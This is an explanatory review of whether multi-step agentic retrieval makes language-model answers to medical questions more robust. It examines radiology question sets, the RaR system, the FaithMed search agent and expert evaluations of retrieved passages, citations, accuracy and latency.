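# Does agentic retrieval make language-model answers more robust? Evidence from medical question answering

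## Search tools, medical questions and the meanings of a robust answer

In agentic retrieval, software gathers information before a large language model answers a question. It plans what to look up, runs several searches, rewords those that find little and combines the results. This could make answers to medical questions more accurate, more stable or both. In several tests average accuracy rose, with the biggest gains in small and mid-sized models and little change in the largest. On a few questions, however, a large share of the models tested switched from the right option to a wrong one.

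A language model is trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store whatever medical knowledge it gains. When a doctor types in a question, the model uses these parameters to produce a likely continuation. The parameters stay fixed after training. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes three resulting problems. The model's knowledge can be incomplete, wrong or out of date, it tends to invent an answer when it doesn't have one, and it cannot point to the passage that supports a correct answer.

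Outdated knowledge is a bigger problem in medicine than in many subjects because medical recommendations change. Professional societies revise guidelines, regulators withdraw drugs, and a new trial can reverse the advice of a few years earlier. Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, tested 25 models in July and August 2025 and listed the date at which each model's knowledge stops. This was September 2021 for GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, and September 2024 for GPT-5, so their knowledge was almost four years and nearly one year out of date when they were tested.

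Retraining is an awkward remedy because, as Tang and colleagues point out, it requires access to the parameters, which the owners of commercial models do not give. It also costs more as the data grow and can damage the model's existing abilities. Search leaves the model unchanged. Software finds documents and gives them to the model with the question. An editor can correct or add documents at any time, and a reader can check the sources. These benefits depend on what the search finds, and Wind and colleagues warn that the retrieved text may itself be wrong.

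The age of a model's training data matters more for questions about dosing recommendations, which may change within a year, than for questions about the appearance of a benign cyst on a mammogram. Most of the radiology questions described below require a diagnosis from a description of findings. If search helps with these, it probably does so by supplying details the model learned poorly, and only rarely by supplying information newer than its training data.

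### Three ways of answering a question

A slightly simplified question from the radiology tests serves as an example throughout. A patient has whole-body symptoms, and a scan shows a dark mass in the left upper chamber of the heart, next to the wall between the two upper chambers. The options are a myxoma (a benign heart tumour), a papillary fibroelastoma (a small benign growth, usually on a heart valve), a rhabdomyosarcoma (a cancer of muscle tissue) and a blood clot.

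In zero-shot answering, the model gets only the question and the four options. It picks an option based on what its parameters contain about heart tumours, and it usually picks one even if they contain very little.

Conventional retrieval, which most papers call retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, adds one search before the model answers. In the version that Wind and colleagues used for comparison, a helper model extracted up to five keywords from the question. The software then fetched matching articles from Radiopaedia, a peer-reviewed radiology reference site, and put the three passages closest to the question into the prompt. For the heart mass, that search might return a general article on cardiac tumours that doesn't explain how to tell a tumour from a clot, and the model would have to answer without searching again.

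Agentic retrieval searches in several steps. In Wind and colleagues' system, a language model called the orchestrator plans separate research on each of the four diagnoses: myxoma, fibroelastoma, rhabdomyosarcoma and clot. It searches Radiopaedia, rewords a query when it finds too little, and writes an evidence report with the points for and against each diagnosis. The model under test then reads the report and chooses a diagnosis.

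The word "agentic" describes a wide range of systems. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define agents as systems that act, observe the effect and adapt. A language model becomes an agent with the help of a harness, the code that calls the model, passes its requests to tools such as a search engine and loops until the task is finished. Tang and colleagues distinguish agents from pipelines by who decides the order of the steps. The designer of a pipeline fixes the order in advance, while the model in an agent chooses as it goes whether to search, what for and how often. The radiology system falls between the two by this definition, since the designers fixed the plan of one section per option and capped the search attempts, while the orchestrator chose and reworded the queries.

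In these tests, the orchestrator, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, did the searching once for each question, and every tested model read the same report without searching itself. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) used the same system to study 34 models in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*. They called this condition "agentic" in that preprint but renamed it "shared-evidence", a more exact label, in the journal version, *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering* (2026). A gain in such a test shows that models can use a good report, but not whether they could have put one together themselves.

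Small differences in the prompts also affect the comparison. According to the preprint of the 25-model study, *Agentic large language models improve retrieval-based radiology question answering* (2025), the zero-shot prompt told the model to select the most appropriate option, while the conventional-retrieval prompt added that it should say so if it didn't know the answer. A model that said it didn't know scored nothing, whereas a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. This puts conventional retrieval at a disadvantage, though probably a small one.

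### What "robust" can mean

People who call an AI system robust may mean any of five properties, and a system can have some without the others.

The most familiar meaning is accuracy, the share of questions that one model answers correctly. A higher score is good, but it is an average over questions, so it doesn't show which ones the model now gets right and which it has started to get wrong.

Another meaning of robustness is that different models reach the same correct answer. Farajiamiri and colleagues argue that this matters in practice because a hospital may change its supplier, a vendor may release a new version, or a service may send some queries to a cheaper model, and the doctor may not notice. If the answer depends on which model is running, the system is fragile even when every model scores well on average. Their measure, cross-model robustness, is the share of a panel of models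 that answers a given question correctly. It differs from agreement, because models can also agree on a wrong answer.

Run-to-run consistency is whether a system gives the same answer when asked the same question twice. Answers can vary because language models normally choose words partly at random, and because a search engine may return different pages from one day to the next. Neither radiology study measured this consistency. Wind and colleagues turned off the randomness and collected one answer per question. Farajiamiri and colleagues used the least variable settings each model allowed and also collected one answer per question in each condition.

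Another meaning of robustness is stability when the wording or the evidence changes. If one doctor writes "mass in the left atrium" and another writes "left atrial lesion", the diagnosis should be the same. Changes in evidence are harder to handle, since a good system should change its answer when it finds a better source, but not because of irrelevant or misleading text. A test has to separate these two cases.

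The last property is the absence of severe failures on the worst questions. Average accuracy barely reflects such failures. The larger radiology study had 169 questions, so if every model went from right to wrong on one of them, average accuracy would fall by only about 0.6 percentage points. A high average does not help a patient whose case resembles that question. The radiology results show two kinds of failure. In a robustness collapse, the share of models with the right answer falls steeply once they have read the evidence report. In a high-consensus failure, at least 80% of the models agree while fewer than 40% are right.

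An invented example shows that these properties do not always occur together. Five models answer ten questions. Without search, four of the five models answer each question correctly, and the model that is wrong changes from one question to the next. With an evidence report, all five are right on nine questions. On the tenth, the report is misleading, and all five choose the same wrong option.

| | Without search | With the evidence report |
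|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 50 | 40 | 45 |
| Questions on which all five models agree | 0 | 10 |
| Questions that most models get right | 10 | 9 |
| Models right on the worst question | 4 | 0 |

Accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%, and so has the average share of models that are right on a question. The models used to disagree on some questions and now agree on all of them. But a doctor who follows the majority of the five models used to be right on all ten questions and is now wrong on one. The doctor has no warning of the error, because all five models give the same answer.

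Search can also raise a model's accuracy while making its results less consistent across repeated runs. Suppose that one of the models always gets an eleventh question wrong without search, and gets it right on half of its runs with search, depending on which pages turn up. Its expected accuracy on that question rises from zero to 50%, but it no longer gets the same result on every run.

### The two radiology question sets

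Much of the radiology evidence rests on 169 questions in two sets, which Farajiamiri and colleagues call Benchmark-RadQA and Board-RadQA. The same research group produced both studies that use these sets, and two of its members wrote the smaller set.

Benchmark-RadQA has 104 questions with four options each. Eighty come from the Case Collection of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), a public archive of peer-reviewed cases, and cover 18 branches of radiology. The question writers used the patient's history and the written description of the images, but left out the images themselves and any possible diagnoses listed in the case. Radiologists with 5 to 14 years of experience wrote the other 24 so that the set would include questions with no earlier version online. Farajiamiri and colleagues concede that some models may have been trained on the public RSNA cases. If so, those models'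 zero-shot scores are too high, and search has less room to show a benefit.

None of the 104 questions came with the three wrong options that the tests required, so two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, drafted them. A board-certified radiologist reviewed every option and revised or discarded those that did not pass. In the drafting prompt, which they print in full, Wind and colleagues ask for difficult distractors and suggest synonyms of the correct answer as one source. That suggestion is odd because a synonym of the correct answer is also correct, and the reviewer had to catch any such options.

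The review may have missed some of them. One question describes a 66-year-old woman with a breast lump that contains fat and has a calcified rim. The options include an oil cyst, which is a harmless pocket of fat left by damaged tissue, and "BI-RADS 2", the category radiologists use for benign breast findings. An oil cyst is a benign finding, so a doctor could defend either choice.

The choice of drafting model also creates a possible conflict, because o3 was one of the 25 models tested. Wind and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the radiologist's review and the simple right-or-wrong scoring remove most of the risk. That seems reasonable for o3's score, though neither safeguard helps with ambiguous options.

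Board-RadQA has 65 questions with five options each. Two board-certified radiologists, with nine and ten years of experience, wrote them to match the German radiology training curriculum as taught at the Technical University of Munich. The abstract of the 25-model study describes them as real board-exam questions, but the methods section describes new questions built from representative cases and key concepts, so "board-style" is the safer term. According to the researchers, neither the questions nor their wording appears in online case collections or known training data.

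The sources disagree about how this set got its wrong options. Wind and colleagues write that they formatted it "following the same pipeline as ExtendedQA", their name for the 24 questions by radiologists, which implies that a language model drafted the options. The journal version by Farajiamiri and colleagues calls the set "non-converted" and uses it to argue that their main result does not come from converting questions to multiple choice. If the first description is right, that argument is weaker.

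Both sets are small. One question changes a model's accuracy by about one percentage point on Benchmark-RadQA and one and a half on Board-RadQA, so a five-point gain for one model can mean three to five more correct answers.

Both sets are also text only, which removes a large part of what radiologists do. The model reads a description by someone who has already looked at the scan, found the abnormality and put it into words. *Comparative Performance of Seven Mainstream Large Language Models* (Huang, Samvelian and colleagues, 2026) used a real 2022 examination for American radiology trainees, in which 64 of the 106 questions came with images. Models have done worse on such questions in the studies so far. A later benchmark study, *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, cites two tests in which GPT-4-family systems did worse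 with images than with text. A good score on the 169 questions therefore gives little indication of how well a model would read a scan.

Multiple-choice tests also leave out much of what a radiologist can do at work, such as comparing a scan with last year's, telephoning the referring doctor, asking for another examination or reporting that the findings fit two diagnoses. The tests accept only one letter. They also guarantee that the right diagnosis is on the list, which helps agentic retrieval considerably because the orchestrator builds its research plan from the options. For the heart mass, it had four candidates to look up before the first search. Wind and colleagues explain that they chose the format only to make scoring reproducible, and that they intend the system for open questions such as "what is the most likely diagnosis given these findings?" For those questions, the orchestrator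 would have to come up with the candidates itself and could easily search for the wrong ones.

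## How a multi-step retrieval system prepares an answer

Radiology Retrieval and Reasoning (RaR), the system behind both radiology studies, uses three language models for each question. Mistral Large, a 123-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral AI, first reduces the question to keywords. GPT-4o-mini then orchestrates the research, and the model under test answers from the resulting report. Wind and colleagues adapted the system from Open Deep Research, an open-source program for automated research by the software company LangChain. Each step depends on the one before it, so an early mistake can affect all the later steps.

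### Reducing the question to keywords

Mistral Large receives the full question and returns one line of comma-separated keywords. This removes phrases such as "What is the most likely diagnosis?", which would only add noise to the search. The answering model is not given the keywords. One question describes a 15-year-old boy with a curved spine, frequent nosebleeds and a lung nodule found by chance on X-rays of his back. Mistral Large kept his age and sex, the lack of earlier illness, the direction of the curve, the nosebleeds and the position of the nodule.

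Other summaries change the meaning. In another question, a 61-year-old man has a growth on his chest wall so large that it "impaired his vision of his feet". Mistral Large turned this into "vision impairment", which could send a search towards eye diseases. Wind and colleagues present this list as a good example and don't mention the change. The change did little harm here, since a radiologist rated the evidence as relevant and both models with reported results for this question answered correctly.

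Losing a detail could matter more for the mass in the left atrium. Myxomas usually grow from the wall between the heart's two upper chambers, while clots more often form in a small pouch at the side of the left atrium. If the keywords didn't mention that wall, the search would lose one of the best clues for telling a myxoma from a clot.

Wind and colleagues chose Mistral Large because GPT-4o-mini and an older Llama model wrote longer or less complete summaries. Based on their own reading of the results, they report that keywords made the search more precise, but they did not record how often the search found useful material without keywords.

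### Planning and searching

The orchestrator starts with the keywords and the answer options. It gives each section of its plan to a research module, a part of the program that investigates one diagnosis. For the heart mass, four modules work in parallel. A shared memory holds the plan, the evidence and the drafts.

A drawback of this division of labour is that no module specifically looks up what distinguishes a myxoma from a clot, even though diagnosis depends largely on comparison. A search for either one may turn up an article that compares them, but otherwise the comparison isn't made until the report's conclusion or the final answer.

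A module's first query contains only the essential terms of its option, such as "cardiac myxoma". Later queries add findings from the question, for instance "cardiac myxoma interatrial septum". If the results are poor, the module simplifies the query or tries synonyms. It makes at most four attempts, so a question with four options can take up to 16 searches. If the module still has too little information after the fourth attempt, it records this in its section.

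The queries go through SearXNG, an open-source program that forwards a search to other search engines and collects their results. RaR restricts every query to Radiopaedia, checks the web address of each result and removes duplicates. Wind and colleagues ran their own copy of SearXNG to make the results reproducible. This keeps the software the same, but the outside search engines can still change their rankings.

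For one question about a breast tumour, the evidence closely follows the answer options, which were fibrosarcoma, phyllodes tumour, metaplastic carcinoma and fibromatosis. Wind and colleagues list the seven most relevant pages, and one or two of them relate to each option.

Accurate keywords don't guarantee useful results. One patient had very dense spots in the lung arteries after vertebroplasty, the injection of cement into a damaged vertebra. The keywords included both the spots and the procedure, yet the radiologist rated the retrieved evidence as irrelevant. All 25 models still correctly answered that cement had leaked into the lungs, presumably because their training data covered this complication.

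A failed search can also mislead the answering model. A module may find little about a diagnosis because Radiopaedia covers it thinly or because the queries were poor, and the model could mistake the thin section for evidence against the diagnosis. Wind and colleagues do not report how often a module used all four of its attempts, so it is hard to tell how common this problem is.

### Writing the report and answering from it

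Each module turns the text it found into a section with a short summary, the points for and against its diagnosis, and links to the Radiopaedia pages. The orchestrator then adds an introduction with the patient's details and a conclusion that compares the options without favouring one, as it did with the four diagnoses in the heart case.

Unlike a human reader, the answering model can't open the links to check GPT-4o-mini's summary. If the summary omits a qualifier such as "usually" or lists a feature under the wrong diagnosis, the model has only its own knowledge to catch the mistake.

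Even an accurate report can be hard to use, because one finding may fit several options. In the breast tumour case, the important clue was a build-up of the protein beta-catenin in the nuclei of the tumour cells. GPT-3.5-turbo, answering with the report, described this as typical of fibromatosis, possible in phyllodes tumour and metaplastic carcinoma, and usually absent in fibrosarcoma. It chose fibromatosis, but it contradicted itself. When it discussed fibrosarcoma, it wrote that the patient's tumour lacked the protein in its nuclei, and under the other three diagnoses it wrote that the protein was there.

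Wind and colleagues give the boy with nosebleeds as an example of models failing to use good evidence. All 25 models chose a pulmonary arteriovenous malformation, an abnormal direct connection between an artery and a vein in the lung. These malformations often occur in people with an inherited condition that causes nosebleeds. The reference answer was a pulmonary varix, a widened vein. The report explained that a varix has no direct connection between an artery and a vein, and Wind and colleagues argue that the models should have used this to rule out the malformation. The radiologist also chose the malformation without the report, but corrected the answer after reading it.

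The models' error may be more understandable than this suggests, because the question mentions a nodule but not the vessels leading to it. A report can explain how a varix differs from a malformation, but it can't show which one the boy has, and his nosebleeds do point towards the malformation.

### When the answering model does its own searching

In RaR, the model that answers takes no part in the search. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which the answering model does the searching, using two small open models from Alibaba, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. The model receives a medical question. At each turn, it writes down its reasoning and then either sends a query or gives its final answer.

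If the model sends a query, its turn ends, and a search tool returns passages from a fixed collection of research abstracts, textbooks, clinical guidelines, Wikipedia and the medical reference work StatPearls. The next prompt contains the earlier queries and results. The model has to cite any passage it uses by turn and number, and it is instructed not to make up search results. The cycle repeats until the model answers.

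This means the model has to word each query itself. In one example, a patient had coccidioidomycosis, a fungal lung infection, and the question was how many criteria for a body-wide inflammatory response the patient met. The untrained 4B model searched for the infection's symptoms and treatment. After training, it searched for the exact thresholds for temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cells, which it needed to count the criteria.

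Zhang and colleagues trained the models with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever scored above average. The model tried each question eight times, and an attempt scored 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, marked every step against a checklist of 15 yes-or-no criteria, which clinicians had helped to write. Three of them concern searching:

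- The model should name a specific gap in its knowledge and aim the query at it.
- A later search should go beyond what earlier ones found.
- The query should keep any detail that could change the answer, for example that a patient who needs protection against tetanus is taking steroids.

Training then combined the two kinds of score. For step *k* of attempt *i*, the signal was

*A*(*i*, *k*) = *A*outcome(*i*) + 0.05 × *A*process(*i*, *k*).

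Each term on the right is a score minus the average of its comparison group, divided by the group's standard deviation. For the outcome, the group is the eight attempts at the same question, and for the process, it is the steps that the model took after seeing similar evidence. If two of the eight attempts are right, every step in those two gets an outcome term of about +1.73, and every step in the other six gets about −0.58. A step with checklist marks one standard deviation above its group's average gains another 0.05, so the final answer usually has a much larger effect than the checklist. When all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, the outcome term is zero and only the checklist separates good steps from poor ones.

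The table gives average accuracy over seven medical question sets, in per cent.

| Method | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 38.3 | 49.9 |
| Passages fetched in advance | 40.3 | 50.1 |
| Own searches, no extra training | 38.6 | 52.5 |
| Own searches, trained on final answers only | 41.0 | 56.5 |
| Own searches, trained on answers and steps (FaithMed) | 47.8 | 61.2 |

Before training, the smaller model did better with passages fetched in advance, and the larger one did better with its own searches. Zhang and colleagues suggest that very small models struggle to run a search but can still use text they are given. The smaller model's results fit this. The larger model's advantage with its own searches comes entirely from MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculation questions, where it scored 29.6% with its own searches and 10.3% with passages fetched in advance. On the other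 six question sets, it averaged 56.3% with its own searches and 56.8% with passages fetched in advance.

Training helped both models much more than the choice of search method did. It probably improved their reasoning as well as their searching, because the checklist also rewards careful reasoning about the patient. Zhang and colleagues did not train a comparison model without search, so their results can't separate the two effects.

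A model that controls its own search can decide not to search. To make examples for one version of the training, Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, answer 2,650 questions in the same way, and kept 15,900 correct attempts. These contained 28,368 steps, including one answer per attempt, so DeepSeek-R1 searched about 0.8 times per attempt on average. RaR, by contrast, researches every option of every question, however easy the question is.

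### What a shared report leaves untested

Farajiamiri and colleagues gave every model the same report so that differences between the models' answers would come from how they used the evidence, not from one model finding better evidence. The design is sound for that purpose, but any flaw in the report reaches every model.

The design can't test whether a model would search when necessary, write a good query, identify a useless result or stop at the right time.

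GPT-5 read reports that GPT-4o-mini had written and might have found better evidence by searching for itself, so its result with RaR could understate how much search can help it. For a very small model, the result probably overstates the benefit, because the gain depends on planning and searching that the model may be unable to do. This fits the result for Qwen3 1.7B, which did better with passages chosen for it than with its own searches.

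Wind and colleagues recommend RaR to hospitals with limited computing power, as a way for small models to approach the accuracy of large ones. But a hospital that installs an 8-billion-parameter model would still need Mistral Large for the keywords and GPT-4o-mini for the report, so it would save computing power only on the last step.

### Where the time goes

Wind and colleagues timed 19 of their 25 models on the 104 questions of Benchmark-RadQA. The average response took 54 seconds without search and 324 seconds with RaR. Preparing the reports for all 104 questions took 10,555 seconds, so they calculated that this step accounts for about 101.5 of the additional 270 seconds per question.

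The answering models take the other 170 seconds or so, because they have to process a long report and they write more. In the larger study by Farajiamiri and colleagues, the median answer grew from fewer than 300 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to more than 650.

This second overhead depends heavily on the model. The last column of the table leaves out the 101.5 seconds for the report.

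| Model | No search (s) | With RaR (s) | RaR without report building (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 1.4 | 108.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 93.2 | 192.3 | 90.8 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 78.5 | 216.7 | 115.2 |
| Mistral Large | 43.9 | 369.7 | 268.2 |
| Qwen 3-235B | 97.5 | 1,703.3 | 1,601.8 |

Llama3-Med42-8B became 77 times slower, but nearly all of its response time was the wait for the report. Qwen 3-8B is a reasoning model, so it writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. It took more than a minute and a half with or without the report, so RaR only doubled its response time.

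Qwen 3-235B was an extreme case, taking 28 minutes per question. On the 65-question Board-RadQA it took only 268 seconds per question, and Wind and colleagues don't explain the difference. They calculated the overall average from six groups of models, so one very slow model raises it considerably. Of the 17 models with individual times, nine took less than three minutes per question. On Board-RadQA the average rose from 35 to 168 seconds.

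These figures understate the delay because Wind and colleagues replaced unusually long response times with the average of the model's other times. They also didn't time conventional retrieval, so we don't know how much of the delay a single search would have avoided.

They consider the delay acceptable when there is no emergency, but are unsure whether RaR is practical in acute care, where a doctor may need an answer within a minute or two. They suggest, among other things, starting the search only when the model is uncertain. This would avoid the delay on easy questions, but a model that was confidently wrong would answer without looking anything up.

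## Whether the needed evidence is found and used

Accuracy scores do not show whether a wrong answer came from a search that missed the important fact or from a model that had the fact in its prompt and did not use it. They also do not show whether a right answer came from the search or from the model's training. To separate these cases, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had medical experts check the passages, the citations and the responses. The results here come from the December 2026 revision of the study except where noted. They tested conventional retrieval, so their results describe the problems that an agentic system would have to overcome.

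### Scoring by must-have statements

Half of the 200 questions came from conversations between patients and doctors on an online consultation platform. The other half were United States Medical Licensing Examination practice questions, which often describe a patient at length before asking for a diagnosis or the next step. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, answered every question with and without search, giving 800 responses.

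The search covered 23.9 million articles from PubMed, the database of biomedical research, as well as Wikipedia, 18 textbooks, StatPearls and guidelines from nine organisations. A program called MedCPT converted the question and each passage into a list of numbers, then ranked the passages by how close their numbers were to the question's. The 16 closest passages went into the prompt.

Kim and colleagues scored everything against must-have statements, which are single facts that an adequate answer must contain. For example, an answer to a patient who asks whether poison ivy is contagious might need to say that the rash doesn't spread from person to person. Clinicians had already marked these statements for the patient questions, and GPT-4o extracted them for the exam questions from explanations by human experts. To check the extraction, a medical student labelled 293 statements and agreed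 with GPT-4o on about 81% of them, so the list for the exam questions is reasonable but not exact.

Eighteen experts made 80,482 judgments. Nine medical students compared each passage with each must-have statement and matched the references in the responses to the passages. Nine doctors in specialist training then judged whether each claim in a response was correct and whether the response contained the must-have statements. They did not know which model had written a response or whether it had used search. When a second expert repeated a sample of the judgments, the two agreed closely on which passage a reference came from (Krippendorff's alpha 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but only moderately on whether a claim was correct (0.51).

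### From the passages to the response

On average, three or four of the 16 passages retrieved for each question were relevant (21.8%), and for 31% of questions none were. Together, the passages covered 40.7% of the must-have statements. In the 2025 version of the study, only about 15% of the passages for exam questions were relevant, a lower share than for patient questions.

Ranking passages by their similarity to the question probably explains much of this. The passage a doctor needs may describe the one finding that separates two diagnoses, and it need not resemble the question. Ranking by similarity can also return useless passages. For the poison ivy question, the search returned passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, and Llama-3.1-8B used some of this material in its answer.

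The models then cited only part of the relevant evidence that the search had found. The passages that GPT-4o cited covered 30.6% of the must-have statements, and those that Llama-3.1-8B cited covered 22.1%. According to the 2025 version, 41% of the passages GPT-4o cited were relevant, as were 43% of those Llama cited. That is about twice the share among all 16 passages, so the models chose better than chance. But GPT-4o cited only about half of the relevant passages in its prompt, and Llama little more than a quarter. These figures measure citation rather than use, since a model can use a passage without citing it or cite one that played no part in its answer.

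The responses became slightly worse with search. The share of GPT-4o's responses with no factual error fell from 68% to 62%, or by about 12 responses in 200. The size of this drop is uncertain because the experts agreed least on factual correctness. Still, Llama-3.1-8B also became less accurate with search, and both models left out more of the must-have statements.

Irrelevant passages were associated with false claims. For example, GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that had used this dose to measure how the body processes the drug but had not examined which dose was safe.

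Models were more likely to omit a must-have statement when the search had missed its supporting passage. Kim and colleagues sorted the must-have statements by whether the model had cited the supporting passage, had received it in the prompt but not cited it, or had not received it because the search missed it. They then checked whether the same model had included each statement when it answered without search. When the passage was missing or uncited, the model often left out a fact that it had given without search.

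The fact was evidently still in the model's parameters. The model probably left it out because it treats the passages as the material for its answer. In the case of the heart mass, a model might mention where myxomas usually grow when it answers without retrieval, but omit this after reading 16 passages about blood clots. A doctor would find the omission hard to notice, since the response would still read well and each sentence could be true.

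### Repairing the search

Kim and colleagues then made two changes, one to find better passages and one to remove bad ones. The first was query reformulation, in which the model answers the question without search, and its reasoning and answer, with references removed, replace the question as the search query. For the heart mass, the query would be a paragraph about myxomas, the wall between the chambers and the reasons to doubt a clot. That paragraph resembles a textbook passage more than the patient's description does. The model then answers again from the original question and the new passages, without seeing its first answer.

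Kim and colleagues filter out bad passages with a copy of Llama-3.1-8B that they trained on 3,200 of the experts' judgments. It labels each of the 256 highest-ranked passages as useful or not, and the best-ranked useful ones, up to 32, go into the prompt. If the filter rejects everything, the answering model works without passages, which should reduce the omissions described above.

The filter makes many mistakes. Its F1 score was 0.62 out of 1, which combines the share of accepted passages that are relevant with the share of relevant passages that the filter accepts. GPT-4o, without special training, scored 0.44 on the same task.

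Kim and colleagues tested the repaired system on 2,374 questions from five medical benchmarks and on 1,278 case descriptions with four answer options from the JAMA journals' Clinical Challenges. The table lists the models by their benchmark accuracy without search. The other columns show the percentage-point change from each model's score without search.

| Model | Benchmarks, no search (%) | Conventional retrieval | Repaired retrieval | JAMA cases, conventional | JAMA cases, repaired |
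|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9 | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0 | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2 | −0.3 | +3.1 | not tested | not tested |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4 | −1.1 | +0.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1 | −1.4 | +1.3 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3 | −0.7 | +1.5 | not tested | not tested |
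| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2 | −2.0 | −1.0 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Conventional retrieval lowered benchmark accuracy for six of the nine models. The repair beat conventional retrieval for every model, but the two strongest, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, did best without search. GPT-5.4's remaining one-point loss and GPT-4o's half-point gain on the benchmarks are both small enough to be chance.

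Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models already contain most of the established knowledge in the searched collection, so the passages add little and can still mislead. The benchmarks rarely include questions about a guideline that changed last month or one hospital's own protocol, where search would help a strong model more. The study therefore gives no reason to use search with GPT-5.4 for exam questions, and provides little evidence about its use for new information.

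The average over five benchmarks also hides large differences between them. On MedMCQA, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 52.8% without search to 62.0% with conventional retrieval and 64.8% with the repair, so most of the gain came from conventional retrieval. On MedQA, conventional retrieval lowered the score from 67.2% to 63.6%, and the repair raised it to 74.0%. MedQA's questions describe patients at length, while most of MedMCQA's are short, and a short factual question probably makes a better search query.

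Each change also helped by itself. For Llama-3.1-8B, the filter alone raised the score 3.9 points above the score without search, and reformulation alone raised it 4.8 points, compared with 6.6 for both together. For Llama-3.1-70B, reformulation alone gave nearly all of the gain.

Retrieval helped the smaller models more when there were no answer options. Kim and colleagues gave the two Llama models 2,019 hospital dermatology consultation records from Yale, cut off before the doctor's assessment, and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. Llama-3.1-8B ranked a documented diagnosis first in 44.2% of cases without retrieval, 52.4% with conventional retrieval and 54.7% with the repair. Llama-3.1-70B gained 5.3 points with the repair but showed no clear gain with conventional retrieval. The records could not be sent to commercial models, so GPT-5.4 was not tested on this task.

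Two dermatologists in training also reviewed 40 of the smaller model's lists without knowing which method had produced them. With the repair, 85% of the lists had an appropriate diagnosis among the top three, compared with 72.5% without search, though 40 cases are too few to be sure of the difference. Six of the 40 lists missed a severe or urgent diagnosis whether the model used no search, conventional retrieval or the repair.

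The experts repeated their checks of the passages on 27 JAMA cases. The repair raised the share of relevant passages among the top eight from 41.7% to 53.7%, but 36.3% of the passages the model cited were still irrelevant. The search found nothing relevant in six cases, compared with five before the repair.

Part of the reason is that the model's first guess influences how it reformulates the query. In one case, a child had ehrlichiosis, a bacterial infection spread by ticks. Without retrieved evidence, the model favoured parvovirus B19, so it searched for parvovirus and missed the evidence for ehrlichiosis.

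### Whether more searches recover from a bad start

An agentic system could have searched again in the ehrlichiosis case. It might have found the right disease or collected more pages about parvovirus. Kim and colleagues did not test this, because their study ran exactly one round of retrieval for every question.

Some studies of medical systems that search in several rounds report gains. *From Conflict to Consensus* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) had a model write several answers to the same question, turned their disagreements into search queries and repeated the process until the answers converged. Average accuracy over seven medical question sets was 6.8 points higher than that of the model alone. *SEMA-RAG* (Huang, Chen and Cheng, 2026) describes a system that keeps searching until it judges the evidence sufficient. The paper reports that the system scored an average of 6.46 points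 higher than the strongest competing method across five question sets and five models.

Neither figure isolates the effect of the extra searches. Writing several answers and taking the most common one can raise accuracy without any search, and SEMA-RAG also adds separate steps for interpreting the case and weighing the evidence. The system by Wu and colleagues searches only when the candidate answers disagree, so like any system that searches only when a model is uncertain, it doesn't search when the model is consistently wrong.

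Outside medicine, researchers have followed individual searches more closely. *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (2026) compared an agent with a single search on 120 history questions. On the 18 questions where the agent found the key document only after its first round, its average quality score was 0.54 higher. On another question the agent scored 2.00 and the single search 4.75, because the agent's later queries led it towards plausible but wrong evidence. Overall, the agent had no consistent advantage.

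Rewording a query doesn't always bring up new pages. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes a run in which twelve rounds of searching returned 60 results but only 28 different documents. The early rounds had settled on a neighbouring topic, and the search program kept returning the same group of pages however the agent phrased its query.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, measured how common such recoveries are. They ran six open models as agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult general-knowledge questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators had marked the documents that contain each answer, so the researchers could see which of an agent's searches found one.

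If the agents didn't find useful documents early, they usually never did. Between 78% and 94% of searches added no new evidence, and after 25 searches every agent had found a document with the answer for nearly as many questions as it ever would, within ten percentage points. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were two to three times as long as successful ones. The weakest agent, gpt-oss-120b, typically searched 33 times per question and got 38.0% right, while GLM 5.1 typically searched 14 times and got 74.1% right. Long searches were probably more a result of failure than a cause, since an agent that hasn't found the answer keeps looking.

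How much a missed document matters depends on whether the model could answer the question unaided. On 366 of the questions, some agents found a document with the answer and others did not. Almost none of the agents could answer these questions from memory. Those that found a document were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%.

The gap is similar but smaller for specialised biomedical questions. In tests of four retrieval methods, *BioMem* (2026) reports accuracy of 77% to 88% when the search returned a source with the answer and 12% to 16% when it did not. On ordinary diagnostic questions, such as the one about cement in the lung arteries, models depend much less on the search.

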